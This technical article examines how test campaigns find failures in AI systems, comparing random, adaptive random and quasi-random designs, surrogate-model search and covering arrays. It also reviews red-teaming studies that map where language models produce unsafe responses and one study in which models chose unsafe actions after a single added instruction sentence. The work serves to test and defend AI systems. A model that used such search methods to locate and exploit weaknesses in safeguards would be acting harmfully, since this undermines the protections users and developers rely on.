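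Awasthi and colleagues report that their method needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid. Random testing is a fairer comparison. Drawing settings at random from the same grid would find both kinds of failure after about 37 tests on average, and fewer than 1 in 200 such campaigns would still be missing one of them after 150 tests. The greedy rule did much worse than random testing. Thompson sampling needed a median of fewer than 100 tests to find each kind, so it is unclear whether it beat random testing.

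Adaptive search can help more when failures are rarer. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) searched for layouts of three obstacles on a winding track that would make a simulated car controlled by a neural network crash. In 20 searches with each method, random sampling needed an average of 182 layouts to find a crash, a genetic algorithm 194, and Bayesian optimisation 123. Their method, which repeatedly modifies earlier layouts, needed 89.

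Random search took an average of 182 layouts to find a crash, but individual searches varied so much that this average has a standard error of about 40. Given that error, the lead of the paper's own method over random search is fairly convincing, but Bayesian optimisation's lead could be chance. The paper did not test Halton points or any other quasi-random design. At roughly one crash in 182 random layouts, an initial design of 20 random tests would contain a crash only about a tenth of the time. The adaptive phase would usually have to start from near misses, which helps only if the score measures how close each test came to failing.

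## Do evenly spread tests find clustered failures sooner than random ones?

An adaptive search is easier if its initial design contains a failure. Since 2001, software-testing researchers have studied whether spreading tests evenly finds the first failure sooner. They mostly test ordinary programs that take numbers as input, and their argument for even spread doesn't involve a surrogate model.

### Blocks, strips and points

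The argument depends on failing inputs lying next to one another. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews several studies that found this in numerical programs. In one, Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually every fault caused failures in one connected region. If failing inputs cluster, passing ones do too, so the neighbours of a test that passed will probably pass. The next test therefore has a better chance of failing if it is far from every test that passed.

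Researchers distinguish three failure patterns. In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact patches. In a strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band, and in a point pattern, they are scattered over the whole space, singly or in tiny groups. Spreading tests evenly helps little with a point pattern, because a passing test gives almost no information about nearby inputs. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which covers 140 papers, reports that blocks and strips are more common than point patterns.

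A single wrong number in a program can make its failures form a strip. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The program checks whether x + y is greater than 3 when it should check whether it is greater than 4, so it fails when the sum is between 3 and 4. These failures form a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the possible inputs. The driving system would have a similar strip if a shadow hid the pedestrian only at certain combinations of sun height and distance.

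Chen, Kuo and colleagues believe that numerical failures cluster because neighbouring inputs usually lead to similar computations. A tester can't assume this of a neural network, and clustering in language models needs separate evidence. Simulations by Fremont and colleagues offer some support for clustering in driving systems, since most of the unsafe cases they found formed one cluster.

### Moving away from earlier tests

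Chen, Leung and Mak's adaptive random testing picks its first test at random. For each later test, it draws ten random candidates and runs the one whose nearest earlier test is farthest away. Although the method is called adaptive, it uses only the positions of earlier tests, not their scores, so a tester could work out the whole sequence before running any of it. This makes it a space-filling design, similar to those that place each new point as far as possible from the others.

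Chen, Leung and Mak tried adaptive random testing on 12 small numerical programs in which they had planted errors, such as a changed operator or constant. They averaged the number of tests up to the first failure over 3,000 runs. Random testing needed between about 560 and 3,070 tests, depending on the program. Adaptive random testing reduced that number by 34% to 52% on nine programs and by 11% on another. The reduction on the remaining two was less than 2%, which could be chance.

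They needed so many runs because the number of random tests before the first failure varies widely. Merkel, in *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, shows that this number follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean when failures are rare. Estimating the mean to within 5%, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 runs. Comparing one Halton campaign with one random campaign therefore gives almost no evidence of which design finds its first failure sooner.

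Quasi-random testing, which Chen and Merkel introduced later, takes its tests from a low-discrepancy sequence instead. *Randomized Quasi-Random Testing* (Liu and Chen, 2016) compared both methods with random testing on 801 faulty versions of four numerical programs. Quasi-random testing with randomly shifted Sobol' points needed fewer tests than random testing to find a failure in 800 of the 801 versions. On average, it needed 60% as many tests for the program with one input, 76% for the programs with two and three inputs, and 90% for the program with four.

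The reduction in tests seems to shrink as inputs are added, but with only four programs, some other difference between them could be the cause. Sobol' points usually beat adaptive random testing on the programs with one and two inputs, and usually lost to it on the other two. Liu and Chen did not try Halton points, which would probably behave much like Sobol' points with so few inputs.

### Why the saving stops at half

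Suppose a space divides into 1/θ identical tiles, and the failure region fills exactly one of them, but the tester doesn't know which. Each random test hits the region with probability θ, so random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find it. A tester who runs one test in each tile is equally likely to find the failure on any of the 1/θ tests, and so needs (1/θ + 1)/2 on average. For a region that takes up 1% of the space, the averages are 100 and 50.5 tests.

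No other arrangement can do better if every point of the space is equally likely to lie in the failure region. Any given test then has a probability of at most θ of being the first to hit the region, so the chance that n tests have all missed it is at least 1 − nθ. Adding up the chances that the search is still going after 0, 1, 2 and more tests gives its average length:

average number of tests ≥ 1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ) + … + θ = (1/θ + 1)/2

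Chen and Merkel proved a more general version in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). As Chen and colleagues explain in the 2009 review, even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, cannot cut the average number of tests by more than half. The same limit applies with several regions. One of the 12 programs in the 2004 experiment needed 52% fewer tests, but the excess over half is within the experiment's margin of error.

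Adaptive random testing already came close to the limit on many programs, so a better way of spacing tests could improve on it only slightly. Chen and colleagues conclude that further improvement has to come from information about where the failures are. No test results exist when the initial design is chosen, but a tester may have this information from experience with similar systems.

Spreading tests evenly also prevents long, unlucky searches. In the example with a 1% region, a tester who visits the tiles in turn always finds the failure within 100 tests. Random testing fails to find it within 100 tests in 37% of campaigns, and needs about 300 tests or more in 5%.

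### Is the saving worth its cost?

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that adaptive random testing is of little practical use. They considered the failure rates in earlier case studies unreasonably high, and ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificially introduced faults. Calculating distances took so much time that adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On one well-known small program, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even for a small, fixed number of tests, ignoring computing time, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

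The tiling example helps explain that small difference. With n tests, the chance of hitting the failure region is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ for random tests and at most nθ for any other arrangement. When nθ is small, the two are almost equal. If one input in 10,000 fails, 100 random tests find a failure 0.995% of the time, and the best arrangement finds one 1% of the time. Even spacing helps by preventing several tests from landing in the same failure region, but random tests rarely land there together when failures are that rare.

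The objection about computing time doesn't apply to AI systems. With ten candidates per test, a campaign of 100 tests requires 49,500 distance calculations, which take well under a second. A single simulator run or graded conversation usually takes far longer. The calculations become a serious burden only for fast programs that rarely fail. If one input in a million fails, even a perfect method needs half a million tests on average, and choosing them this way would take more than a trillion distance calculations.

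*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* makes a related mathematical argument that random testing is generally more efficient than even the most effective systematic method once analysis takes more than a certain amount of time per test. In the tiling example, spreading tests evenly roughly halves the number needed, so it saves time as long as choosing a test takes less time than running it.

Meyer, whose group's work had been criticised, accepted part of the objection in *Testing insights* (2011), agreeing that testers should judge a method by the faults it finds in a given time. His group had extended adaptive random testing to object-oriented programs, and its version usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. Meyer also doubted the value of artificial faults, which tend to be slips like a minus sign in place of a plus rather than errors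 in a programmer's reasoning. The same doubt applies to the favourable results, because Chen, Leung and Mak also used artificial faults, as did Liu and Chen.

Other researchers have tried to speed up the distance calculations. According to *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams* (2025), the resulting methods often find fewer faults or have no guarantee on running time. Halton and Sobol' sequences avoid this problem because they don't use distances. For AI systems, then, the important criticism is that spreading tests evenly helps very little when failures are rare compared with the number of tests.

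### The numbers for 100 tests

In the pedestrian campaigns run by Majumdar and colleagues, 100 Halton points had a dispersion of 0.041, so at least one point was certain to land in any box-shaped failure region covering more than 4.1% of the space. This guarantee adds little over random testing, because 100 random tests have a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.959¹⁰⁰) of hitting a given region of that size, whatever its shape.

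The 100 random points in the same experiment left an empty box of 9.2%. This is consistent with the 98.5% because, although a random design usually leaves a large gap somewhere, a particular failure region is unlikely to lie inside it.

If the failure region covers 1% of the space, random tests find it with probability 63%. The Halton design isn't guaranteed to find it, but may still have a better chance than random tests. The table compares the probability for random tests with the highest probability any arrangement can achieve if every point is equally likely to lie in the failure region.

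| Region's share of the space | 20 random tests | Best possible with 20 | 100 random tests | Best possible with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 20% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 2% | 9.5% | 10% |

Spreading tests evenly helps most when the failure region fills about 1/n of the space, where n is the number of tests. For an initial design of 20 tests, that is about 5%. Random tests almost always hit much larger regions, and no design is likely to hit much smaller ones. If the driving system's failures fill only 1% of the square, spreading the 20 tests evenly raises the chance of finding a failure before the adaptive phase from 18% to at most 20%.

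Real sequences do not reach these limits. In Liu and Chen's simulations, shifted Sobol' points needed an average of 68 tests to find a square failure region covering 1% of the possible settings of two parameters. Random testing needs 100 and the limit is 50.5, so the Sobol' points achieved about two-thirds of the possible saving.

### Thin strips

If the driving system fails whenever the sun's height is within a narrow band, whatever the pedestrian's distance, the failure region is a strip across the whole square. Suppose the band covers 1% of the range of heights and could be anywhere in it. A 10-by-10 grid tests only ten heights and hits the band about 10% of the time. A hundred random tests hit it 63% of the time, and the first 100 Halton points hit it 85% of the time.

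Liu and Chen simulated this kind of failure with up to four parameters, only some of which affected whether a test failed. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure when 1% of inputs fail, which is 100 for random testing.

| Parameters that matter | Adaptive random testing | Shifted Sobol' points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 96 | 57 |
| 1 of 4 | 98 | 56 |
| 2 of 4 | 109 | 67 |
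| 3 of 4 | 105 | 76 |

Tests that are far apart can still have nearly the same value of the parameter that matters, so adaptive random testing does no better than random testing here. Sobol' points keep most of their advantage because they are also evenly spread over each parameter and each pair of parameters. This is a good reason to prefer a low-discrepancy sequence to a distance-based design when some parameters may not matter.

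The diagonal band from the faulty program contains no box larger than 0.25% of the square, so a dispersion of 0.041 doesn't guarantee that a test will land in it. But the band covers 3.5% of the square, so 100 random tests hit it at least once 97% of the time. The twelfth Halton point is the first to hit it, whereas random testing needs about 29 tests on average. The Halton points could take longer to hit a band elsewhere in the square.

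### Several small clusters

Dividing the failures among more clusters reduces the benefit. Suppose m clusters of equal size lie in unrelated places and together take up a share θ of the space. After n tests, the chance of having missed a particular cluster is at least 1 − nθ/m, so the chance of having missed all of them is at least (1 − nθ/m)ᵐ. Adding up these chances as before gives an average of at least about

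m / ((m + 1) θ)

tests before the first failure. The largest possible saving over random testing is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is half for one cluster, a third for two and only 9% for ten.

Liu and Chen's simulations agree with this. With many equal clusters, none of the evenly spread methods clearly beat random testing. The methods did better when one cluster was much larger than the others, and their advantage grew with that cluster's share of the failures. By the reasoning above, if one cluster holds half of the failures and the rest are spread across many tiny clusters, the best possible saving is about 26%.

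The time to the first failure suits ordinary software, because programmers usually stop to fix a fault when they find it. AI testers are more likely to keep looking for other kinds of failure. If there are five clusters of 1% each, 100 random tests find 3.2 of them on average and find all five in only 10% of campaigns. An ideally spread design could find all five every time. With ten clusters of 0.1% each, 100 random tests find 0.95 clusters on average, and no design of that size can be expected to find more than one. Even spread therefore helps find a variety of failures only if the individual clusters are large enough.

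When failures cluster, a tester who finds one has reason to expect more nearby. A tester who only wants to find more failures should therefore search near the first one, but a tester looking for a different cluster should search away from all earlier tests, whether they failed or passed.

### Ten parameters

The chance that a random test hits a failure region depends only on the region's share of the space, so 100 random tests still have a 63% chance of hitting a region that fills 1% of the space when there are ten parameters. But a cube of that size extends over 63% of every parameter's range, so it is no longer a small cluster. A cube that extends over only a fifth of each range fills about one ten-millionth of the space, and a campaign of 100 tests would hit it about once in 100,000 tries, however the tester arranged the tests.

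A failure is much easier to find if it depends on only two of the ten parameters. A region that covers a fifth of the range of each of those two takes up 4% of the space, and 100 random tests have a 98% chance of hitting it at least once. With ten parameters, a small campaign is therefore likely to find only failures that depend on a few of them or that occur over a wide range of conditions.

Adaptive random testing can do worse than random testing in this setting. *Enhanced random testing for programs with high dimensional input domains* (Kuo, Sim and colleagues, 2007) explains this by dividing the space into a central box and an outer layer of equal volume. With ten parameters, the outer layer takes up about 3% of each parameter's range at either end. Adaptive random testing puts more than half its tests there, because the points farthest from earlier tests tend to lie near the edges, but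 a cube-shaped failure region is more likely to overlap the central box than the outer layer.

Kuo and colleagues corrected this by swapping the tests near the edges with those near the centre. The modified method beat random testing at every failure rate they tried, with one, three, six and nine parameters, but the simulated failure regions were all cubes, which favours tests in the middle. With ten parameters, any axis-aligned cube filling more than 0.1% of the space must contain the centre point, so a single test there would find it. The factor-of-two limit does not apply here because central points are more likely to fail than others. If the driving system fails only at extreme settings, such as the lowest sun and the nearest pedestrian, moving tests towards the centre would make the failure harder to find.

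In simulations with a single cube-shaped failure region and up to ten parameters, Liu and Chen's randomised Sobol' points always needed fewer tests than random testing. The advantage shrank as the number of parameters grew. An ordinary Halton sequence is riskier because it uses large bases for later parameters. If failures occur only within a band covering 1% of the tenth parameter's range, the first 100 Halton points have a 37% chance of including at least one in the band, compared with 63% for random points. Randomly scrambling the Halton sequence raises the chance to about 70%.

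## What goes wrong in the surrogate model when failures cluster?

After the initial design, the surrogate model's predictions determine where the search goes next. Those predictions rely on nearby inputs getting similar scores, so their accuracy depends on the shape of the failure region. The studies of numerical programs and driving simulators mostly found connected failure regions, but the results for language models are more mixed.

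### Maps of failure in language models

In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues mapped where language models misbehave. They placed each prompt in a square by how indirectly it words its request and how much authority its writer claims. They divided the square into a 25 by 25 grid and ran 15,000 tests on each model. Two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse behavior. The researchers kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell and counted the cell as failing if that score was above 0.5.

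| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Failing cells | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere. In the map of GPT-OSS-20B, failing and passing cells are interspersed. GPT-5-Mini never crossed the threshold. These models are now old, but shorter campaigns on newer ones also found many failing cells. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,000 tests filled about 145 cells, of which 85 failed.

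The maps are weaker evidence about shape than they look. The researchers chose the two axes, and a language model placed the prompts on them, so two prompts in one cell may be requests for quite different things. Each cell also keeps only its worst prompt, which exaggerates failure. For GPT-OSS-20B, 15,000 tests over 227 cells is about 66 tests per cell. If every prompt had the same 1.5% chance of failing, about 63% of those cells would contain a failure. The map shows 64%, so the mosaic could be largely chance.

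The clean result for GPT-5-Mini depends on the scoring too. Half of the score comes from the judges' votes and half from their average probability, so a response that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50.

### Clusters or isolated failures?

Other studies test more directly whether one failure predicts another nearby. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) sampled five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures. In a separate run of 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those prompts (16%) produced at least one failure.

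They then ranked the apparently safe prompts by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding had failed in the first run. An embedding represents each text as a vector of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The top tenth contained 2.31 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would, and 1.82 times as many for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Failures therefore cluster in the embedding, but only loosely, since more than 60% of the prompts in even Qwen's top tenth never failed.

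Clustering looks even weaker among closely related prompts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. Each model tried every prompt six times. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. The correlation between results within a family was 0.09 to 0.20.

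When failures are rare, a failing prompt will often be the only one in its family by chance. If each prompt failed independently 5% to 12% of the time, 82% to 92% of failing families would have exactly one failing prompt. The results therefore show slight clustering. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt, so the isolated failures were not random accidents. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed responses.

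Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model had already failed, so their selection may favour unusual cases. Most of the errors also came from misreading images, so they may be weak evidence about unsafe behaviour.

Failures can also be hard to group by wording. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took rewordings that had made a Qwen model fail and sorted them into 12 groups. No group yielded a clear rule, and the strongest link between a group and failure was an excess of only about 8%.

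Failures may instead be related in ways the text does not reveal. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 benchmark tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them. This produced 25 groups and left 3% of the tasks ungrouped, compared with 45% when grouping by text alone. The difference is probably exaggerated, because more than half of the pass-or-fail results were missing and Saban filled them in with each model's average, which makes tasks look more alike.

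These findings are compatible if the chance of failure varies slowly between topics but irregularly between wordings. A surrogate model could then learn which topics are risky, but paraphrases of a passing prompt could still fail.

The boundary between passing and failing can also be abrupt. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the responses of safety-trained models as bimodal, meaning that the models mostly either refuse or comply. *History Anchors* (2026) reports an extreme case. Four leading models had to choose an action in 100 scenarios, and they never chose an unsafe one under neutral instructions but did so 91% to 98% of the time when the instructions included one more sentence. Two prompts that differ by a sentence would normally count as neighbours, so a score function like this is nearly flat on each side of the boundary and changes sharply across it.

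### Seven passing seeds

A one-dimensional example shows how a surrogate model can miss a cluster. In this version of the driving campaign, the pedestrian's distance is fixed and only the sun's height, u, varies. The car scores 0.1 everywhere except between u = 0.66 and u = 0.72, where a shadow hides the pedestrian and the car scores 0.9. The first seven Halton points are the eighths from 1/8 to 7/8. The car passes at all seven because the failing interval lies between two of them, 5/8 and 3/4.

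For simplicity, use the exponential kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential:

k(a, b) = α² exp(−|a − b| / ℓ)

With this kernel and no noise, a prediction inside a gap depends only on the tests at its two ends. If the gap has width h and both ends scored y, the prediction at its middle has mean μ and standard deviation σ, where

μ = m + (y − m) / cosh(h / 2ℓ)

σ = α √tanh(h / 2ℓ)

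As before, suppose the tester expects an average score m of 0.3 with a standard deviation α of 0.2. The table shows what different length-scales imply for the middle of the gap, where the car really scores 0.9. The second column compares how probable the seven results are under each length-scale.

| Length-scale ℓ | Likelihood, relative to ℓ = 0.03 | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of failure |
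|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 in 25 million |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Practically zero |
| Infinite | Unlimited | 0.10 | 0 | Zero |

Software usually picks the length-scale with the highest likelihood. Seven equal scores would be unlikely if the function changed quickly, so a longer length-scale always fits them better. The fitted model therefore predicts the same score everywhere, with no uncertainty.

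In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, Karvonen and Oates (2022) proved that this happens for a broad class of kernels whenever all results differ from the expected average by the same amount, even with only two tests. Fitting the variance at the same time does not prevent it, and neither does choosing the length-scale by cross-validation, which tests how well the model predicts each result from the others. Exactly equal scores are rare in physical measurements but common when a judge gives whole-number grades or the target system refuses every request.

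Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, notes that if all scores are equal and the software estimates the average and variance from them, expected improvement is zero everywhere. It then can't guide the search, so the next test is arbitrary, though it might land in the gap.

The search is more likely to miss the gap if the car performs slightly worse somewhere else. Suppose the car also brakes a little late when the sun is low, so the seed at 1/8 scores 0.4 instead of 0.1. The best-fitting length-scale is then 0.59, and expected improvement is 0.038 at u = 0 but only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the middle of the gap. The search therefore tests low sun next, where there may be no failure.

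Bull proved that on some smooth functions such a search, if it uses expected improvement with a fitted variance and noise-free results, will almost certainly never get close to the worst point, however many tests it runs. Bull's example has flat stretches, like the passing scores here. The usual variance estimate divides a measure of the total variation by the number of tests. Each new test on a flat stretch adds almost nothing to the total but increases the number of tests, so the estimated uncertainty falls everywhere, including in untested areas.

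A tester who simply continued the Halton sequence would find the failure on the thirteenth test, at u = 11/16.

### One failing seed

A failing seed causes the opposite problem. If the seed at 1/8 falls in a separate cluster and scores 0.9 while the other six still score 0.1, the best-fitting length-scale drops to about 0.065. The model's prediction for the gap is then no longer certain, and the predicted chance of a failure in the middle of the gap is about 0.1%.

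Even so, the search does not go there. Expected improvement counts only scores above the highest so far, which is now 0.9. It reaches 0.013 beside the failing seed and is about 0.0000004 in the middle of the gap, so the next test is within 0.005 of the known failure. If that test also scores 0.9, expected improvement is still higher between the two failures than in the gap, because a normal distribution always leaves some chance of a higher score.

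This behaviour is reasonable if the goal is to find the single worst score, but it is a poor way to find other kinds of failure, as the greedy rule in Awasthi and colleagues' driving tests showed. Even a search for one optimum can settle on the wrong point. In *Greed is Good* (2019), a rule that always tested the point with the best predicted score never got near the optimum of one test function, while rules that sometimes explored got near it in some runs.

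### One length-scale for plateaus and cliffs

Changing one seed's score from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the fitted length-scale from infinity to 0.065. No value in between suits the whole function. A standard kernel gives any two points the same distance apart the same correlation, but scores stay the same over long distances on a plateau and change completely over a tiny distance at a cliff.

For the squared exponential kernel, the difference between two scores a short distance δ apart has a standard deviation of about αδ/ℓ. With α = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.2, two tests 0.01 apart typically differ by about 0.01. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 over that distance is 80 times as large. The model can fit this jump only with a much shorter length-scale, but then each test on the plateau gives information about only a small neighbourhood. In the full driving campaign, with a length-scale of 0.03, the areas within one length-scale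 of 100 tests cover at most 28% of the square.

The right length-scale also depends on the task. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how quickly a language model's accuracy changes as its standing instructions change. For pairs of instructions at each distance d in an embedding, they computed the semivariogram

γ(d) = ½ × (average squared difference in accuracy)

For a Gaussian process with constant variance, γ(d) equals the variance minus the covariance at distance d, so it levels off at the distance where scores stop being related. This distance was about four times as long on a task of labelling financial terms as on two other tasks. Zhu and colleagues varied the instructions rather than the test inputs, but their method would work for test inputs too. A tester could use it to check whether an embedding gives useful neighbours.

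### Pass-or-fail scores

Pass-or-fail scores make these problems worse. A near miss of 0.4 becomes an ordinary pass, so the seeds are more likely to have equal scores. After the first failure, the best score is 1 and no test can beat it. Expected improvement is still positive near that failure because the normal distribution includes scores above 1, so the search pursues an improvement that is impossible.

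With language models, a pass may also be luck. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how much the responses vary. The verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.02, so the noise is greatest where the model is equally likely to pass or fail. The usual formulas assume that the noise is the same for every prompt.

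Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found that models can also refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept a close paraphrase. These contradictions were widespread in some models and confined to certain subjects in others. The paper's index for grading the contradictions is hard to interpret because it rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike.

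A Gaussian process for classification treats the score as a hidden smooth function and uses an S-shaped curve to convert it into a probability of failure. This keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but it cannot recover the information about near misses that pass/fail labels leave out. A graded score keeps that information if the judge can reliably tell a near miss from a safe response.

### Remedies and what they assume

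The simplest remedy is to keep the length-scale from growing too long, either by setting an upper limit or by using a prior distribution that favours shorter values. With ℓ fixed at 0.03 in the seven-seed example, the model's predicted chance of failure in the gap is 1.1%. Choosing the limit or prior requires some idea of how wide a failure cluster might be, and Karvonen and Oates point out that the choice of prior largely determines the answer. They also considered adding a noise term, which prevents the model from becoming completely certain, but in their experiments the fitted length-scale could still be infinite if the assumed noise was large. Bull stops dividing the variance estimate by the number of tests and spreads tests over the whole space while all scores are equal. This restores convergence in the long run.

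*Level-set objectives.* These look for the boundary where the score crosses the failure threshold t instead of for the highest score. A common rule tests the point with the largest value of

1.96 σₙ(x) − |μₙ(x) − t|

which favours points that are uncertain or predicted to lie near the threshold. It removes the incentive to keep looking for a slightly worse score inside a known cluster. It does not remove capture, however. In the example with one failing seed and a threshold of 0.7, the rule gives −0.20 in the middle of the gap. At the edge of the known cluster, where the predicted score equals the threshold, the value can never fall below zero. The search will keep refining that edge. Moss and colleagues use boundary refinement as only one of three rules, alongside one for exploring and one for sampling likely failures.

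A trust-region method fits a local surrogate model in a box around the best result so far. It enlarges the box after improvements, shrinks it after a series of tests without improvement, and starts again elsewhere once the box is very small. Each box can have its own length-scale, so a plateau in one part of the space does not affect predictions in another. But a local model gives no reason to test distant unexplored regions. The method finds separate clusters only if the starting points are near them, which makes the initial design more important. Running several boxes at once helps, but leaves fewer tests for each.

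Some Gaussian process models allow for sudden breaks in the results. A treed Gaussian process divides the space by cutting one parameter at a time and fits a separate model to each piece. It suits failures that begin at a certain value of one parameter, such as a band of sun heights, but needs many cuts to follow a diagonal boundary. With 100 tests and four pieces, each model has about 25 results to learn from. For each prediction, a jump Gaussian process tries to use only nearby results on the same side of the break. Both methods need results from both sides. Seven passing seeds give no evidence of a break, so neither method would detect the failure in the gap.

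A search can stay diverse by penalising points close to known failures, or by dividing the space into cells and keeping a separate record for each. Munshi and colleagues used cells, choosing a filled one at random, altering its prompt and testing the result, so that one productive cell could not dominate the search. On GPT-OSS-20B, this found 146 failing cells in 15,000 tests, compared with 73 for the best of four other methods. The comparison favours their method, because it was designed to fill the same grid that they used to count the failures.

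A diversity term also needs a measure of distance that separates different kinds of failure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds each failed question together with the model's error, then compares failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that passed. Because the error is known only after the test, this method can organise known failures but cannot place an untested prompt exactly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models' mathematical mistakes formed tighter groups than people's did. The questions behind a tight group of mistakes can still be very different from one another.

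The remaining option is to reserve some later tests for covering places that the surrogate model does not recommend. Bull analysed a search that picks a random point with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise uses expected improvement. Its worst-case error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, even with a fitted variance. The theorem concerns long searches and does not bound the error after 100 tests. *Greed is Good* offers some practical support, since rules with occasional exploratory moves performed more consistently than purely greedy ones. Bossek and colleagues found problems on which random or quasi-random sampling alone beat every surrogate-based strategy they tried.

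Coverage tests are the only remedy here that works without a good model or an earlier failure. In the seven-seed example, ten random tests would have a 46% chance of hitting the failing interval, and at least one of the next six Halton points would be certain to land in it. But ten reserved tests have at most a 10% chance of finding a cluster that fills 1% of the space and could be anywhere.

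## How can tests be spread evenly over prompts?

A Halton sequence spreads points over numerical ranges, such as the range of the sun's height. A prompt's words can be counted, but no obvious number measures how far a question about medicine is from one about tax. To spread prompts evenly, a tester must first decide which prompts count as close together. The tester can do this by listing features that prompts may have, measuring distances between existing prompts, or controlling the program that writes new ones.

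### Covering combinations of features

Suppose a company is testing a chatbot that answers questions from the public. The company describes each prompt by five features, called factors: the topic, the language, the length, the user's role and the tools available to the chatbot. If each factor has two possible values, called levels, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Five more two-level factors would raise the total to 1,024.

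A k-wise covering array is a smaller set of tests in which, for any k factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. With k = 2, five two-level factors form ten pairs with four combinations each, for 40 in all. The six tests below cover all 40.

| Test | Topic | Language | Length | User | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine | English | Short | Public | None |
| 2 | Tax | English | Short | Professional | Web search |
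| 3 | Tax | Spanish | Short | Public | Web search |
| 4 | Tax | Spanish | Long | Public | None |
| 5 | Medicine | Spanish | Long | Professional | None |
| 6 | Medicine | English | Long | Professional | Web search |

Five tests would be too few, but six are enough for up to ten two-level factors. Six different tests drawn at random from the 32 would cover about 34 of the 40 pairs on average, so a random set of the same size does only a little worse. Covering every pair at random takes many more tests. Majumdar and colleagues give a formula for the number of random tests that will cover all k-wise combinations of N two-level factors with probability 1 − δ:

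2ᵏ (k ln N − ln δ)

For the five factors, with k = 2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 25 tests.

The six tests in the table cover only 55 of the 80 three-way combinations. If the chatbot fails only when a professional asks a short question in Spanish, all six will pass.

Even pairwise coverage requires many tests when factors have many levels, because the tests must include every combination of levels from the two largest factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example of nine tests for four factors with 3, 3, 2 and 2 levels. Nine is the minimum because the two three-level factors alone have nine combinations. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on language models by risk category and attack style, using 14 risk categories. Crossing these with ten styles would take at least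 140 tests. A tester limited to 100 tests would have to merge some levels or leave some combinations untested.

### Do failures depend on only a few factors?

The case for covering arrays comes from ordinary software. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that its studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. If no failure involves more than k factors, a k-wise array will include the conditions for every failure. NIST warns that pairwise testing alone is not enough. *TestifAI* (2026) adds that covering arrays are designed for coverage and do not model how combinations of factors affect a neural network's behaviour.

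Researchers have begun to use the method on language models, as in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues). The most informative check is in *M3-Test* (2026), where Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about photographs. They took 1,500 questions and degraded the photograph in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400 on four small open models, so they could replay any smaller set of tests and count what it would have missed.

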